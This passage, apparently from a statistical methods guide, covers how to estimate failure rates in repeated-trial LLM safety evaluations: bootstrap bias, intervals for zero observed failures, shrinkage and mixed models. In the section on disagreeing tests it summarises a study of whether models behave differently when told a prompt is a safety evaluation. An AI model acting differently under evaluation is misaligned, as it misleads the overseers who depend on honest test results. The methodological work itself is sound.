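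The free item effects squared the odds ratio, and adding more prompts would not fix this. With 3,000 prompts on which only A fails and 1,000 on which only B does, the two estimates would still be 9 and 3. *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) explains that the errors in the estimated unit effects do not vanish as the number of units grows if the number of observations per unit stays fixed, and that in nonlinear models these errors carry over to the other estimates. Neyman and Scott described this *incidental parameters problem* in 1948. The item effects are incidental because the analyst isn't interested in them, and each new prompt adds another one to estimate.

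Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Bootstrap inference for fixed-effect models*, work through Neyman and Scott's example, in which each unit has its own mean and all units share one variance. With T observations per unit, maximum likelihood estimates the variance at (T − 1)/T of its true value, the same error that the factor of 5/4 corrects in the fixed-set standard error. Adding units narrows the confidence interval around this wrong value, so with ten observations per unit, a nominal 95% interval for the variance covers the true value 82.7% of the time with 10 units and only 33.0% with 100.

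The bias falls quickly with more trials per prompt. When two models differ only moderately, the estimated log odds ratio is too large by a factor of about n/(n − 1), where n is the total number of trials per prompt across both models. With one trial each, n = 2 and the factor is 2, which squares the odds ratio, as described above. With five trials each, the factor is 10/9, so a true odds ratio of 3 would be estimated at about 3.4.

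An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing failure rates. In the example, A fails on 20 more prompts than B. The biased model's odds ratio is wrong, but its estimate of this difference is exact, because its fitted probabilities on the 40 prompts differ by 0.5, and 40 × 0.5 = 20. This is a good reason to report the difference between two models in percentage points unless the odds ratio has some special use.

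### What shrinkage does to the bias

Shrinking the item effects reduces the estimate of 9, but it doesn't reliably bring it to 3. Suppose the evaluation had 100 prompts, with both models failing on 10 and neither failing on 50. Complete shrinkage gives all prompts the same effect, so the odds ratio comes from the overall rates of 40% and 20%:

(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 2.67.

As the penalty grows, the estimate therefore falls from 9 to 2.67, passing the correct value of 3. With a squared penalty, it reaches 3 at κ of about 0.5. But if both models had failed on 5 prompts and neither had failed on 55, even complete shrinkage would only lower the estimate to 3.05. The penalty that gives the right answer depends on how much the prompts differ, and a penalty that predicts held-out trials well may not give the right answer.

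The odds ratio of 2.67 correctly compares the two overall failure rates, while the odds ratio on any single prompt is 3. When prompts differ in difficulty, the overall odds ratio is closer to 1 than the ratio on each prompt, even without estimation error. An intermediate penalty gives a mixture of the two ratios, which is hard to interpret. With one trial per model, conditional logistic regression needs no penalty and no assumption about how item effects are distributed.

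### Simulating new passes and failures

The *parametric bootstrap* draws new outcomes from the fitted model, which avoids impossible values. If a prompt has a fitted failure probability of 0.2, each of its simulated trials fails with probability 0.2. The analyst then refits the model to the simulated data and repeats the process.

For an overall failure rate, the fitted model again determines which uncertainty the simulations reproduce. If the analyst uses each prompt's own average as its failure probability, the standard error in the running example is 0.73 points, which matches the wild bootstrap's and is slightly below the fixed-set value. If the analyst draws 100 new probabilities from the fitted beta distribution for each simulation, the standard error is 1.93 points, which is right for the population target.

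The parametric bootstrap can also help when estimates are biased. Higgins and Jochmans (*Econometrica*, 2024) proved that it reproduces the bias from incidental parameters along with the random variation. Each simulated data set has known unit effects and a known slope, and refitting the model biases the slope estimate in the same way as in the original fit. The analyst subtracts the known slope from each refitted slope, then subtracts these differences from the original estimate. This gives the same kind of interval as in quantile regression, from β̂ − d_95 to β̂ − d_5. A plain percentile interval would add the bias a second time instead of removing it.

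Higgins and Jochmans simulated a logistic model in which each outcome depends on the previous one. With 100 units, ten observations per unit and moderate dependence, the usual 95% interval covered the true value 11.1% of the time, while the bootstrap interval covered it 96.4% of the time. With 250 units and strong dependence, the usual interval never covered the true value. Coverage was 30.4% and 59.3% with two formulas for removing the bias, and 91.7% with the bootstrap. *Bootstrap Inference in Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) extends the result to models in which several hidden factors affect each unit differently.

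The proof requires N and T to grow at the same rate, which is less demanding than the condition for penalized quantile regression but still excludes a fixed, small T. With one trial per model, the bootstrap fails badly. In the example with 30 and 10 prompts, the simulations start from fitted probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. On average, only A then fails on 22.5 prompts and only B on 2.5. The estimator squares this ratio of 9 to get 81, so the simulated odds ratios are too large by a factor of 9. Dividing the original estimate of 9 by this factor gives an odds ratio of 1, which would mean that the models don't differ. In about 8% of simulations, there is no prompt on which only B fails, and the estimated odds ratio is infinite.

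With five trials per model, the correction works much better. The original estimate is about 3.4. The simulations overestimate it by roughly the same proportion as it overestimates the true value, so the corrected value is just under 3. The method depends on the statistical model being right, including its assumption that trials are independent given the prompt.

### When no trial fails

None of these bootstraps gives a useful interval when there are no observed failures. If all 500 trials pass, every residual and score is zero, so random weights leave them at zero, and every resample of prompts contains only passes. The interval for the failure rate is therefore [0, 0], and a studentized interval is undefined because it requires dividing by a standard error of zero.

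This can easily happen when the true rate isn't negligible. Suppose item failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.01 and 1, which has a mean of about 1% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.5. A prompt then passes all five trials with probability

(1/1.01) × (2/2.01) × (3/3.01) × (4/4.01) × (5/5.01) = 0.9775,

and 100 prompts all do so with probability 0.9775^100, or about 10%. In 10% of evaluations, then, every resampling interval is [0, 0] and misses the true rate. Its coverage can't exceed 90%, even if it is perfect the rest of the time.

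In another 10% of evaluations, exactly one prompt fails, and only once. In at least 97.5% of resamples, the pairs bootstrap draws that prompt at most three times, so the percentile interval runs from 0% to 3/500, or 0.6%. This upper limit is also below the true rate of 1%, which brings coverage below 80%. All of these misses make the model look safer than it is.

A clean evaluation still gives an upper bound. If n independent trials each fail with probability p, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. The value of n depends on how much the trials on one prompt agree with each other, and the design effect of 1 + 4 × rho supplies it:

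| Assumption about the five trials on a prompt | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (rho = 0) | 500 | 0.6% |
| As correlated as in the running example (rho = 0.48) | 171 | 1.8% |
| Always the same result (rho = 1) | 100 | 3% |

These bounds apply to the population target. For the fixed set of 100 prompts, the 0.6% bound is valid however much the failure rate varies between prompts. This is because trials are independent once the prompt is fixed, and for a given average failure rate, variation between prompts only makes zero failures less likely.

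The middle row is somewhat cautious because the design effect describes variances, not the chance of seeing no failures. With rho at 0.48, the largest population failure rate that would give an evaluation with no failures 5% of the time is about 1.5% across all possible distributions of failure probabilities, and about 1.3% if the distribution is beta.

An evaluator can't tell from data with no failures which row applies, because the between-item and within-item variances are both zero, which makes the estimate of rho 0/0. The evaluator has to take rho from earlier results, such as those of an older model that failed on similar prompts. The values that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on two agent benchmarks, 0.30 to 0.77, would give bounds from 1.3% to 2.4%. Without any earlier results, the only safe bound is 3%, which is the same bound that one trial per prompt would give.

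Very rare failures need other methods because random sampling would take 3 million independent trials without a failure to bound the failure probability at one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ that a model will produce a particular token. Even methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and estimate zero. The paper's alternative moves step by step through the model's internal activations toward the failure. It avoids many of these zero estimates, but it relies on an approximate model of how activations are distributed, and the paper tests it only on transformers with one to four layers.

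### Intervals designed for counts

For independent trials, statisticians have long had intervals whose width stays above zero even when no failures are observed. The *Wilson interval* contains every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed rate. With no failures, the standard error calculated from the observed rate is zero, but the one calculated from a p of 0.5% is not. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a failure count at least as low as the observed one, or of one at least as high, is below 2.5%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior distribution for the rate and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior and k failures in n trials, the interval is the middle 95% of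 a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k.

With no failures in 500 independent trials, the upper ends are 0.76%, 0.74% and 0.73%. They exceed 0.6% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper side.

Bowyer and colleagues compared these intervals in a simulation. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They repeated this with five random seeds and used 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval. Only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage in small samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary, and the bootstrap was as unreliable as the normal interval.

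A second simulation used clustered questions, such as several questions about one text. Each cluster had its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and the strength of the clustering varied at random. Repeated trials on prompts have the same structure, and the median intraclass correlation of about 0.59 was close to that of the running example. Of the intervals tested, only a Bayesian one based on the clustered model had correct coverage in small samples. Intervals based on the ordinary standard error or a cluster-adjusted one did not.

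This result partly reflects the simulation's design, because the Bayesian intervals used the same distributions as the simulation. When true rates are drawn from the prior, a Bayesian interval has exactly the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal interval. But an average over uniformly drawn rates gives little weight to rare failures, since only 1% of the drawn rates are below 1%.

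When the true failure rate is near zero, even the Wilson interval can contain it less often than intended. With 500 independent trials and a true rate just under 0.035%, a single failure gives an interval entirely above the true rate. The chance of at least one failure is 16%, so coverage is only 84%. These misses overstate the failure rate, unlike the bootstrap's.

The clustered Bayesian model gives an upper bound on the failure rate even when no trial fails. For 100 prompts with five trials each and no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 1.9% under the prior that Bowyer and colleagues used. These data contain almost no information about clustering, so that information comes from the prior. An evaluator who uses this model should therefore base the prior on earlier evaluations rather than accept the default.

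A simpler method is the Wilson formula with the equivalent number of independent trials. In the running example, a rate of 6.8% with 171 such trials gives an interval from 3.9% to 11.6%, almost the same as the score bootstrap's. Nobody seems to have tested this method for safety evaluations with three to ten trials per prompt.

### What the evalstats simulations add

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents *evalstats*, a Python package that chooses a statistical method from the type and amount of data. Its defaults come from simulations with 15 to 100 items, using pass-or-fail results, continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5. Some data sets were drawn from artificial distributions, including ones with very many zeros, and others were random subsets of real benchmark results. Each comparison of intervals used 2,000 repetitions for a single rate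 and 300 for a paired difference.

Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case. For paired pass-or-fail results, no bootstrap variant reached the intended coverage, even with 100 items. A smoothed bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each draw, reached the intended coverage for continuous scores and ratings, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

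For a single pass-or-fail rate, evalstats uses the Wilson interval. For the difference between two models, A and B, on the same prompts, it uses the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary prompt on which only A fails and one on which only B fails. If only A fails on 30 of 100 prompts and only B fails on 10, the estimated difference is (31 − 11)/102, or 19.6 points, with an interval from 7.8 to 31.5 points. If neither model fails on any of the 100 prompts, the interval is 0 ± 2.7 points, whereas a bootstrap would report no uncertainty. In the simulations, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for paired results.

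All of this evidence concerns one result per item. The package also includes versions of the Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to future work. An evaluator with five trials per prompt could reduce each prompt to one result, for example by recording whether any trial failed. The tested intervals would then apply to the rate of failing at least once in five trials, not to the average failure rate. Alternatively, the evaluator could treat the prompt averages as continuous scores, for which evalstats recommends an interval computed on a transformed scale.

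### When the bootstrap and the usual test disagree

A safety study with 20 prompts shows how much the choice of method can matter. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when told that a prompt is part of a safety evaluation. They wrote two versions of each prompt, paired each version with each of three descriptions of the context, and collected seven responses to each combination, or 840 per model.

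One test compared a base version of the model OLMo-3 with the version trained to follow instructions, to see whether this training had changed the effect of the evaluation label on harmful compliance, meaning responses that supply the harmful content. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by prompt gave a p-value of 0.025. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.) A studentized pairs bootstrap with 1,000 resamples of the 20 prompts gave 0.18. For refusals, which were much more common, the two methods nearly agreed, at 0.050 and 0.062.

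Harmful compliance was rare in the trained model, with 48 cases in 840 responses, and 29 of those came from a single prompt. Any given prompt is missing from more than a third of resamples. In 26 of the 1,000 resamples the regression had no solution, and some others had so little harmful compliance that the standard error became unstable. Dividing by these standard errors produced extreme ratios, which raised the p-value. The coefficient was steady and kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples.

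Burnat and Davidson therefore rely on 0.025, which is probably too optimistic. In Kline and Santos's simulations, the same kind of test with 20 clusters rejected true hypotheses about twice as often as it should have, even though the outcomes were not rare. The estimate's consistent sign across resamples isn't independent confirmation, because every resample uses the same 20 prompts. The bootstrap's 0.18 is no more trustworthy, since it partly reflects the failure of the standard errors. A score test with the hypothesis imposed would have been better, because the analyst fits the model only once and then flips the signs of the 20 prompts' scores. But it would still have used only 20 prompts, one of which produced most of the trained model's harmful responses.

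## When is shrinkage toward a common value justified?

Shrinkage is justified when the evaluator has no information that separates the prompts, a prompt's failure probability is unrelated to which models ran it and how often, the assumed distribution of failure probabilities is roughly right, and shrinkage improves estimates of the target quantity. Safety evaluations often violate at least one of these conditions. Even then, shrinkage leaves the overall failure rate unchanged if every prompt has the same number of trials. With unequal trials, it can turn a true rate of 6.8% into an estimate of 27.3%.

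### Prompts that the evaluator can tell apart

Prompts are *exchangeable* if an analyst who hasn't seen the results has no reason to expect a higher failure probability from one than from another. The probabilities may still differ a lot. Shrinkage toward a single value relies on exchangeability. When every prompt has the same number of trials, this shrinkage gives the same estimate to all prompts with the same number of failures.

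Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested whether such prompts are alike. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on two small models, five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts passed all of the first five trials, and 16.0% of these failed at least once in the 150. A classifier ranked the 4,923 prompts by risk, using only their wording and the five-trial results of other prompts. In the top tenth of the ranking, 40.8% failed at least once in the 150. On Gemma 3n E4B, 3.8% of the prompts that passed the first five trials failed at least once in the 150, compared with 7.1% in the top tenth.

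The prompts were therefore not exchangeable to anyone who could read them. Simple rules also worked, such as ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed. But a rule that helps with one model may not help with another. The longest tenth of the prompts had 1.64 times the average share of these hidden failures on Gemma but only 0.82 times on Qwen. Expert judgment can mislead too. On a test of graduate-level science questions, NIST found that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models.

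An analyst who can group the prompts into useful categories can shrink each prompt's estimated failure rate toward its category's value instead of one overall value. Suppose 20 prompts in the running example are about cyberattacks, including the eight that failed at least twice. All 20 together have a failure rate of 26%. The other 80 prompts, which include the eight that failed once, have a rate of 2%. The table shows the results of linear shrinkage, with variances estimated within each category when there are two common values.

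| Prompt | Own average | Toward 6.8% | Toward its category's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, no failures | 0% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Cyberattack, five failures | 100% | 83.5% | 90.4% |
| Other, no failures | 0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Other, one failure | 20% | 17.7% | 2.0% |

Shrinking all prompts toward 6.8% also distorts the comparison between categories, because it moves their averages from 26% and 2% to 22.6% and 2.8%. Shrinking toward a separate value for each category leaves those averages unchanged. The overall rate stays at 6.8% either way.

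A category's average is useful only if the category has enough prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used 18 risk categories with about five prompts each and found that failure rates varied strongly between categories. With so few prompts per category, an analyst can use two levels of shrinkage, moving each prompt's estimated failure rate toward its category's rate and each category's rate toward the overall rate.

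### Trial numbers that depend on the failure probability

Suppose 90 prompts fail 2% of the time and the evaluator runs each of them twice, while 10 prompts fail 50% of the time and the evaluator runs each of them 20 times. The average failure probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. On average, the 90 prompts produce 3.6 failures in 180 trials, and the 10 prompts produce 100 failures in 200 trials. Complete shrinkage gives every prompt the pooled rate, 103.6/380, or 27.3%. This is higher than 6.8% because the risky prompts make up a tenth of the set but more than half of the trials.

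Partial shrinkage gives an estimate in between. With the squared penalty, the fitted item effects sum to zero, so the average of the shrunken estimates equals the common value. The common value is a weighted average of the prompts' own averages, where a prompt with T_i trials has weight

T_i / (T_i + κ).

Without a penalty, every prompt has a weight of 1. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to the number of trials.

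| Penalty κ | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (no shrinkage) | 6.8% |
| 1 | 8.6% |
| 2.06 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 16.8% |
| 100 | 25.3% |
| Complete shrinkage | 27.3% |

The ratio of within-item to between-item variance for these prompts is 2.06, so it is a natural choice of penalty. But this penalty makes the estimate about 50% too high without making it more precise. For this fixed set of prompts, its standard error is 1.05 points, compared with 1.00 for the plain average of the prompt averages. A 95% interval around the shrunken estimate would contain the true 6.8% in only about 11% of studies.

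Trial numbers like these can come from an evaluator who gives extra runs to prompts that an older model failed. The plain average over prompts is still unbiased in that case, but not if the extra runs depend on the current model's results. Suppose the evaluator runs all 100 prompts twice and then runs every prompt that failed at least once another 18 times. Pooling all trials now gives about 20.6%, and the plain average over prompts is about 4.1%. The plain average is biased downward because the extra trials tend to lower the measured failure rate of prompts that failed by bad luck, but prompts that passed both runs by good luck get no extra trials and stay at zero.

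The simplest solution is to estimate the overall rate from the first two trials of every prompt and use the extra trials only to study individual prompts. A beta-binomial model fitted by maximum likelihood could use all the trials, because the decision to retest depended only on outcomes in the data. Shrinkage can improve the estimate of the overall rate here, but only if the assumed distribution of failure probabilities is right.

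Discarding incomplete runs also makes trial numbers unequal. For example, if an agent often times out on difficult tasks, those tasks end up with fewer trials. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's web interface with its API, with and without web search. They ran 401 prompts three times under each of the four conditions, producing 4,812 responses, but left refusals out of the accuracy figures. Equal trial numbers can therefore become unequal in the analysis if refusals are more common on some prompts or under some conditions. Discarding runs can also bias a single prompt's average if those runs would have failed more or less often than the rest, and no choice of penalty can correct that bias.

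### Models that ran different prompts

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B behave identically, failing 2% of the time on 50 easy prompts and 50% of the time on 50 hard ones. Model A has four trials on each easy prompt and one on each hard prompt, and model B has the reverse. Pooling the trials gives failure rates of 11.6% for A and 40.4% for B. Comparing the models only within each prompt gives an expected difference of zero. Linear shrinkage with κ equal to the variance ratio, here 2.34, gives a difference of 12.2 points, because it pulls the hard prompts' effects toward zero and part of their difficulty is then attributed to B.

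In 1978, Mundlak argued that economists didn't need to debate whether individual effects were "fixed" or "random", because an analyst can always treat them as random after allowing for their relationship with the covariates. Mundlak did this by adding each individual's average of every covariate to the regression. Here, that average is the share of a prompt's trials that B ran, which is 20% for easy prompts and 80% for hard ones. Adding it accounts for how these prompts differ in difficulty, so the comparison between models uses only differences within prompts. The estimated difference between models is then zero on average, whatever the penalty.

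McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, describe a similar method that splits a covariate into between-group and within-group parts. In nonlinear models, such as logistic regression, it may reduce the bias without removing it completely.

The number of trials can serve as a covariate in the same way. In the example with 2 and 20 trials, the analyst could shrink the two groups of prompts toward separate values, about 2% and 50%. The overall estimate would then be 6.8% on average, whatever the penalty.

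In a fully crossed design, every model runs every prompt equally often. B's share of the trials is then 50% on every prompt, so it can't be related to difficulty. A hard prompt raises both models' average failure rates by the same amount, so its effect cancels in the difference between them. That difference is therefore the same with any shrinkage penalty, but odds ratios still depend on the penalty.

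### The Hausman comparison

In 1978, Hausman proposed a test for whether the prompt effects are related to the covariates. The analyst estimates the difference between the models twice, first using only comparisons within prompts and then with shrinkage. If the prompt effects are unrelated to the covariates, both methods estimate the same quantity, and the shrunken estimate is more precise. The variance of the gap between the two estimates is then the variance of the within-prompt estimate minus the variance of the shrunken estimate.

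In the example, the within-prompt estimate averages 0 with a standard error of 4.10 points, and the shrunken estimate averages 12.2 with a standard error of 3.78. The gap between them has a standard error of √(4.10² − 3.78²), or about 1.6 points, so in a typical study the gap would be more than seven standard errors, which is strong evidence against the shrunken estimate.

A small gap is weaker evidence in favour of shrinkage, because if shrinkage biased the difference by 2 points in a study of this size, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The formula also assumes that all trials are equally noisy, which is false for pass-or-fail trials when prompts differ. An analyst can avoid that assumption by testing the coefficient on Mundlak's added covariate, with standard errors clustered by prompt.

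The analyst needs neither test in a fully crossed design with equal numbers of trials. The tests also can't help when the analyst compares categories of prompts, because each prompt belongs to only one category, leaving no comparisons within prompts.

### Testing whether all prompts fail equally often

If every prompt had the same failure probability, complete shrinkage would be correct. The number of failures per prompt would then follow a binomial distribution, and more variation than this is called *overdispersion*. The usual test statistic is

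T × Σ_i (ȳ_i − ȳ)² / [ȳ (1 − ȳ)],

where ȳ_i is a prompt's average and ȳ is the overall rate. If all prompts are equal, it should be close to N − 1, which is 99 in the running example. The actual value is 292.

The standard reference distribution is unreliable when most prompts have no failures. A safer method is to shuffle the 34 failures among the 500 trials many times and recompute the statistic each time. Here the test would almost certainly show that the prompts differ in failure probability, because two of the 100 prompts failed all five trials. A given prompt with a 6.8% failure probability would do that in about one in 690,000 studies.

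Among the 80 prompts outside the cyberattack category, by contrast, eight failed once and none failed twice. These counts vary slightly less than we would expect if every prompt had a 2% chance of failing on each trial. The estimated between-item variance is therefore zero, so shrinkage moved all 80 estimates to exactly 2% in the category example.

But a study with five trials per prompt can easily miss large differences between prompts. Suppose 60 of these prompts never fail and 20 fail 8% of the time, which also gives an average of 2%. No prompt would fail more than once in 33% of studies, compared with 73% if all 80 had a failure probability of 2%. The observed result is therefore only about twice as likely under equal probabilities as under this unequal split.

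A test could reject the hypothesis that all 80 prompts have the same failure probability whenever at least two of them fail more than once. This test would wrongly reject equality in about 4% of studies in which every probability is 2%, and it would detect the difference between 0% and 8% in only about 30% of studies. Failing to reject equality is therefore a poor reason to treat the prompts as equal.

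Ignoring the difference between 0% and 8% is a serious mistake for individual prompts, because an estimate of 2% would be only a quarter of the true rate for each of the 20 prompts that can fail. The mistake matters less for the overall rate. It makes the pooled standard error for the population target about 10% too small, and the standard error based on the spread of the prompt averages doesn't have this problem.

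### How much do real failure probabilities differ?

The 150-trial runs by Broadwater and Broadwater give the best picture of real safety prompts, because they combine many prompts with many trials.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate in 150 trials | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 trials | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 trials | 27.3% | 5.1% |
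| Average failure rate of the prompts that failed in 150 trials | about 28% | about 12% |

These prompts clearly don't form one cluster. If every prompt had failed 7.54% of the time on Qwen, practically all of them would have failed at least once in 150 trials, but 73% never did. The distribution looks more like a spike near zero with a long tail, though it could also contain several groups. The prompts that failed at least once had an average failure rate of 28%, which fits either a smooth tail or a separate group of very risky prompts. A histogram of the individual failure rates would help settle this, but Broadwater and Broadwater report only summaries.

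Temperature may change the shape of the distribution of failure rates across prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt three times on four models at temperature 0. No trial failed in 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, yet the average failure rate was 14.4%, so the remaining combinations must have failed in about 79% of their trials on average. This suggests a second group of prompts that fail nearly every time, as expected at temperature 0. The 150-trial runs used a temperature of 0.2.

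The paper also concludes that shallow evaluation systematically underestimates operational risk. This is true if risk means the number of prompts that can fail, but not if it means the average failure rate. On Qwen, the average was 7.50% with five trials per prompt and 7.54% with 150.

A prompt that passes 150 trials could still have a failure probability of up to about 2%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied this range by sampling 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1.0. The share of requests with at least one harmful response was 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, 27.1% for Phi-4, 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. When the models gave only their most likely response, the share was between 0.3% and 16.6%. Many prompts near the spike therefore seem to have tiny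 but nonzero failure probabilities.

Errors by the automated judge could explain some of these rare failures. If a judge wrongly labels one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests that never draw a harmful response would still get at least one such label in 10,000 samples.

Smaller studies provide less evidence about how success probabilities are distributed across requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), Llama 2-7B answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A language-model judge found no successful jailbreaks with one response per request, but with 100 responses it found at least one for half of the requests. This could mean that 25 requests are risky and 25 are safe, or that all 50 have a success probability of about 0.7%, which would give each a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 trials. Reporting only whether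 each request ever succeeded does not distinguish between these possibilities.

A common value borrowed from an earlier evaluation should use the same definition of failure as the new one, and preferably the same temperature. In Broadwater's stress tests, which ran 90 prompts with 100 trials each, Gemma's failure rate was 5.4% when only harmful responses counted as failures and 19.5% when responses without a clear refusal also counted.

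### Which assumed shapes fit this spread?

A beta distribution can describe a spike near zero with a long tail. One way to test it is to fit its two parameters to the average failure rate and the share of prompts that failed at least once in the five-trial run. For Qwen, the fitted distribution predicts that about 1,460 prompts would fail at least once in 150 trials, and 1,554 did. For Gemma, it predicts about 210, and 290 did. Part of the Gemma gap could be chance, because only 84 prompts failed in the five-trial run. But both predictions are too low, so the beta distribution may include too few prompts with small but real failure probabilities.

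Standard software for mixed models assumes that the item effects follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. This assumption can also produce a spike near zero, because a wide range of very negative log odds gives probabilities close to zero. Roughly matching the results in the table requires a log-odds variance of about 40 for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. The odds of failure for a prompt one standard deviation above the median are then several hundred times those for the median prompt.

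Much of the evidence that assuming normal effects does little harm comes from less extreme data. McCulloch and Neuhaus conclude that the assumed shape of the effects distribution often matters little, but the variance in their main simulation was 1, and they describe variances of 16 and 32 as huge. Their conclusion may not hold for safety prompts.

### What mixed models gain and what the wrong shape costs

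Keller and colleagues make the strongest practical case for shrinkage in AI evaluation. They fitted *generalized linear mixed models* to simulated data and to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, which cover science questions, reasoning tasks and multilingual knowledge. These mixed models combine random item effects with a link such as log odds. When well specified, they gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals.

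The narrower intervals require stronger assumptions. A plain average needs only independent prompts, while a mixed model also assumes a distribution of item effects. If that distribution is right, it adds real information. NIST notes that mixed models also provide some ways to check their assumptions and can reveal problems with a benchmark's design. But NIST's analysis covered tests of ability rather than safety tests with rare failures, so it doesn't show how well the method handles failure rates of 1% or 7%.

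Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of group effects changes some estimates much more than others. McCulloch and Neuhaus reviewed earlier work and found little change in the estimated effects of covariates that vary within a group, such as a safety instruction included in some trials of each prompt. The intercept, which sets the overall level of the outcome, is more sensitive. One study they cite found a bias of 20% or more in the intercept of a logistic model that assumed normal group effects when the true distribution was skewed.

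In their own simulation, with 200 groups and a strongly skewed distribution, the bias in the intercept was below 10%. The true intercept was −2.5, which gives a failure probability of 7.6% for a group whose effect is zero. A 10% error in the intercept would change this to 6.0% or 9.5%. The average failure probability over all groups also depends on the variance of the effects, so its error could be smaller or larger.

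Adding prompts doesn't remove such a bias, so the interval narrows around a wrong value. If the bias is half a standard error, a nominal 95% interval has 92% coverage. Coverage falls to 83% with four times as many prompts and to 48% with 16 times as many.

Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, studied predictions for individual groups from models that assume one normal distribution when the effects really come from a mixture of several. The wrong assumption almost always made prediction errors larger, especially with many small groups, as is usual in safety evaluations, and it generally made the intervals wider. Average coverage across groups stayed close to the intended level, but the coverage of the standard type of interval varied widely from group to group, even when the assumed distribution was correct. Coverage could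 therefore average 95% across all prompts but be poor for the most dangerous ones.

McCulloch and Neuhaus found a different pattern in their simulation. Assuming the wrong shape increased the squared prediction error by about 5% with two observations per group and about 20% with larger groups. They used one skewed distribution rather than a mixture, which may explain the disagreement. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that small groups are protected from the effects of a wrong shape.

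Vu and colleagues recommend reconsidering a normal distribution if the shrunken effects are clearly not normal. A histogram that looks normal may only reflect the assumption, because with few trials per prompt the shrunken effects tend to take the shape of the assumed distribution. Comparing observed and predicted failure counts is more informative. Running a random subset of the prompts many more times is better still, because it shows directly how many failures the first few trials missed.

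### Choosing by target and design

Shrinkage is most useful for estimating rates for many prompts with low total error or for deciding which prompts to run again. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts by predicted risk rather than shrinking their rates, but they also used other prompts to learn about each one. Among prompts that had passed five trials on Qwen, retesting the top-ranked tenth would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random tenth. About three quarters of the hidden failures were further down the ranking, so a low predicted risk does not prove that a prompt is safe.

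For the worst prompt, more trials are a better use of effort than shrinkage, which pulls down the highest estimates the furthest.

| Target | Design | Recommended approach |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | Equal trials | Plain average; linear shrinkage gives the same rate |
| Overall failure rate | Unequal trials, set before the test | Average the prompt averages without shrinkage |
| Overall failure rate | Extra trials after a failure | Use only the first round, or a probability model whose shape has been checked |
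| Difference between two models | Fully crossed, equal trials | Difference in plain averages; shrinkage gives the same difference |
| Difference between two models | Different prompts or unequal trials | Compare within prompts, or shrink with Mundlak's added covariate |
| Rates for categories of prompts | Equal trials | Plain category averages; shrink them only if categories are small |
| Many individual prompts | Few trials each | Shrink toward category or predicted values |
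| The worst prompt, or the share above a threshold | Few trials each | Run more trials before relying on any estimate |

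## Can a single prompt or model get a valid interval from a few trials?

Five trials of one prompt give a valid interval for its failure probability, but the interval is usually too wide to be useful. Borrowing information from the other prompts makes it much shorter. The shorter interval can have the intended coverage on average over all prompts but still miss the true value far too often for the prompts or models that fail most.

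### One prompt with no failures

If a prompt passes all five trials, the exact 95% interval for its failure probability runs from 0 to 52%, because a prompt that fails 52% of the time still passes five trials in 2.5% of studies. The beta distribution fitted to the running data gives a much lower upper limit. After five passes, its parameters become 0.073 and 6.0, and 97.5% of the updated distribution lies below 13%.

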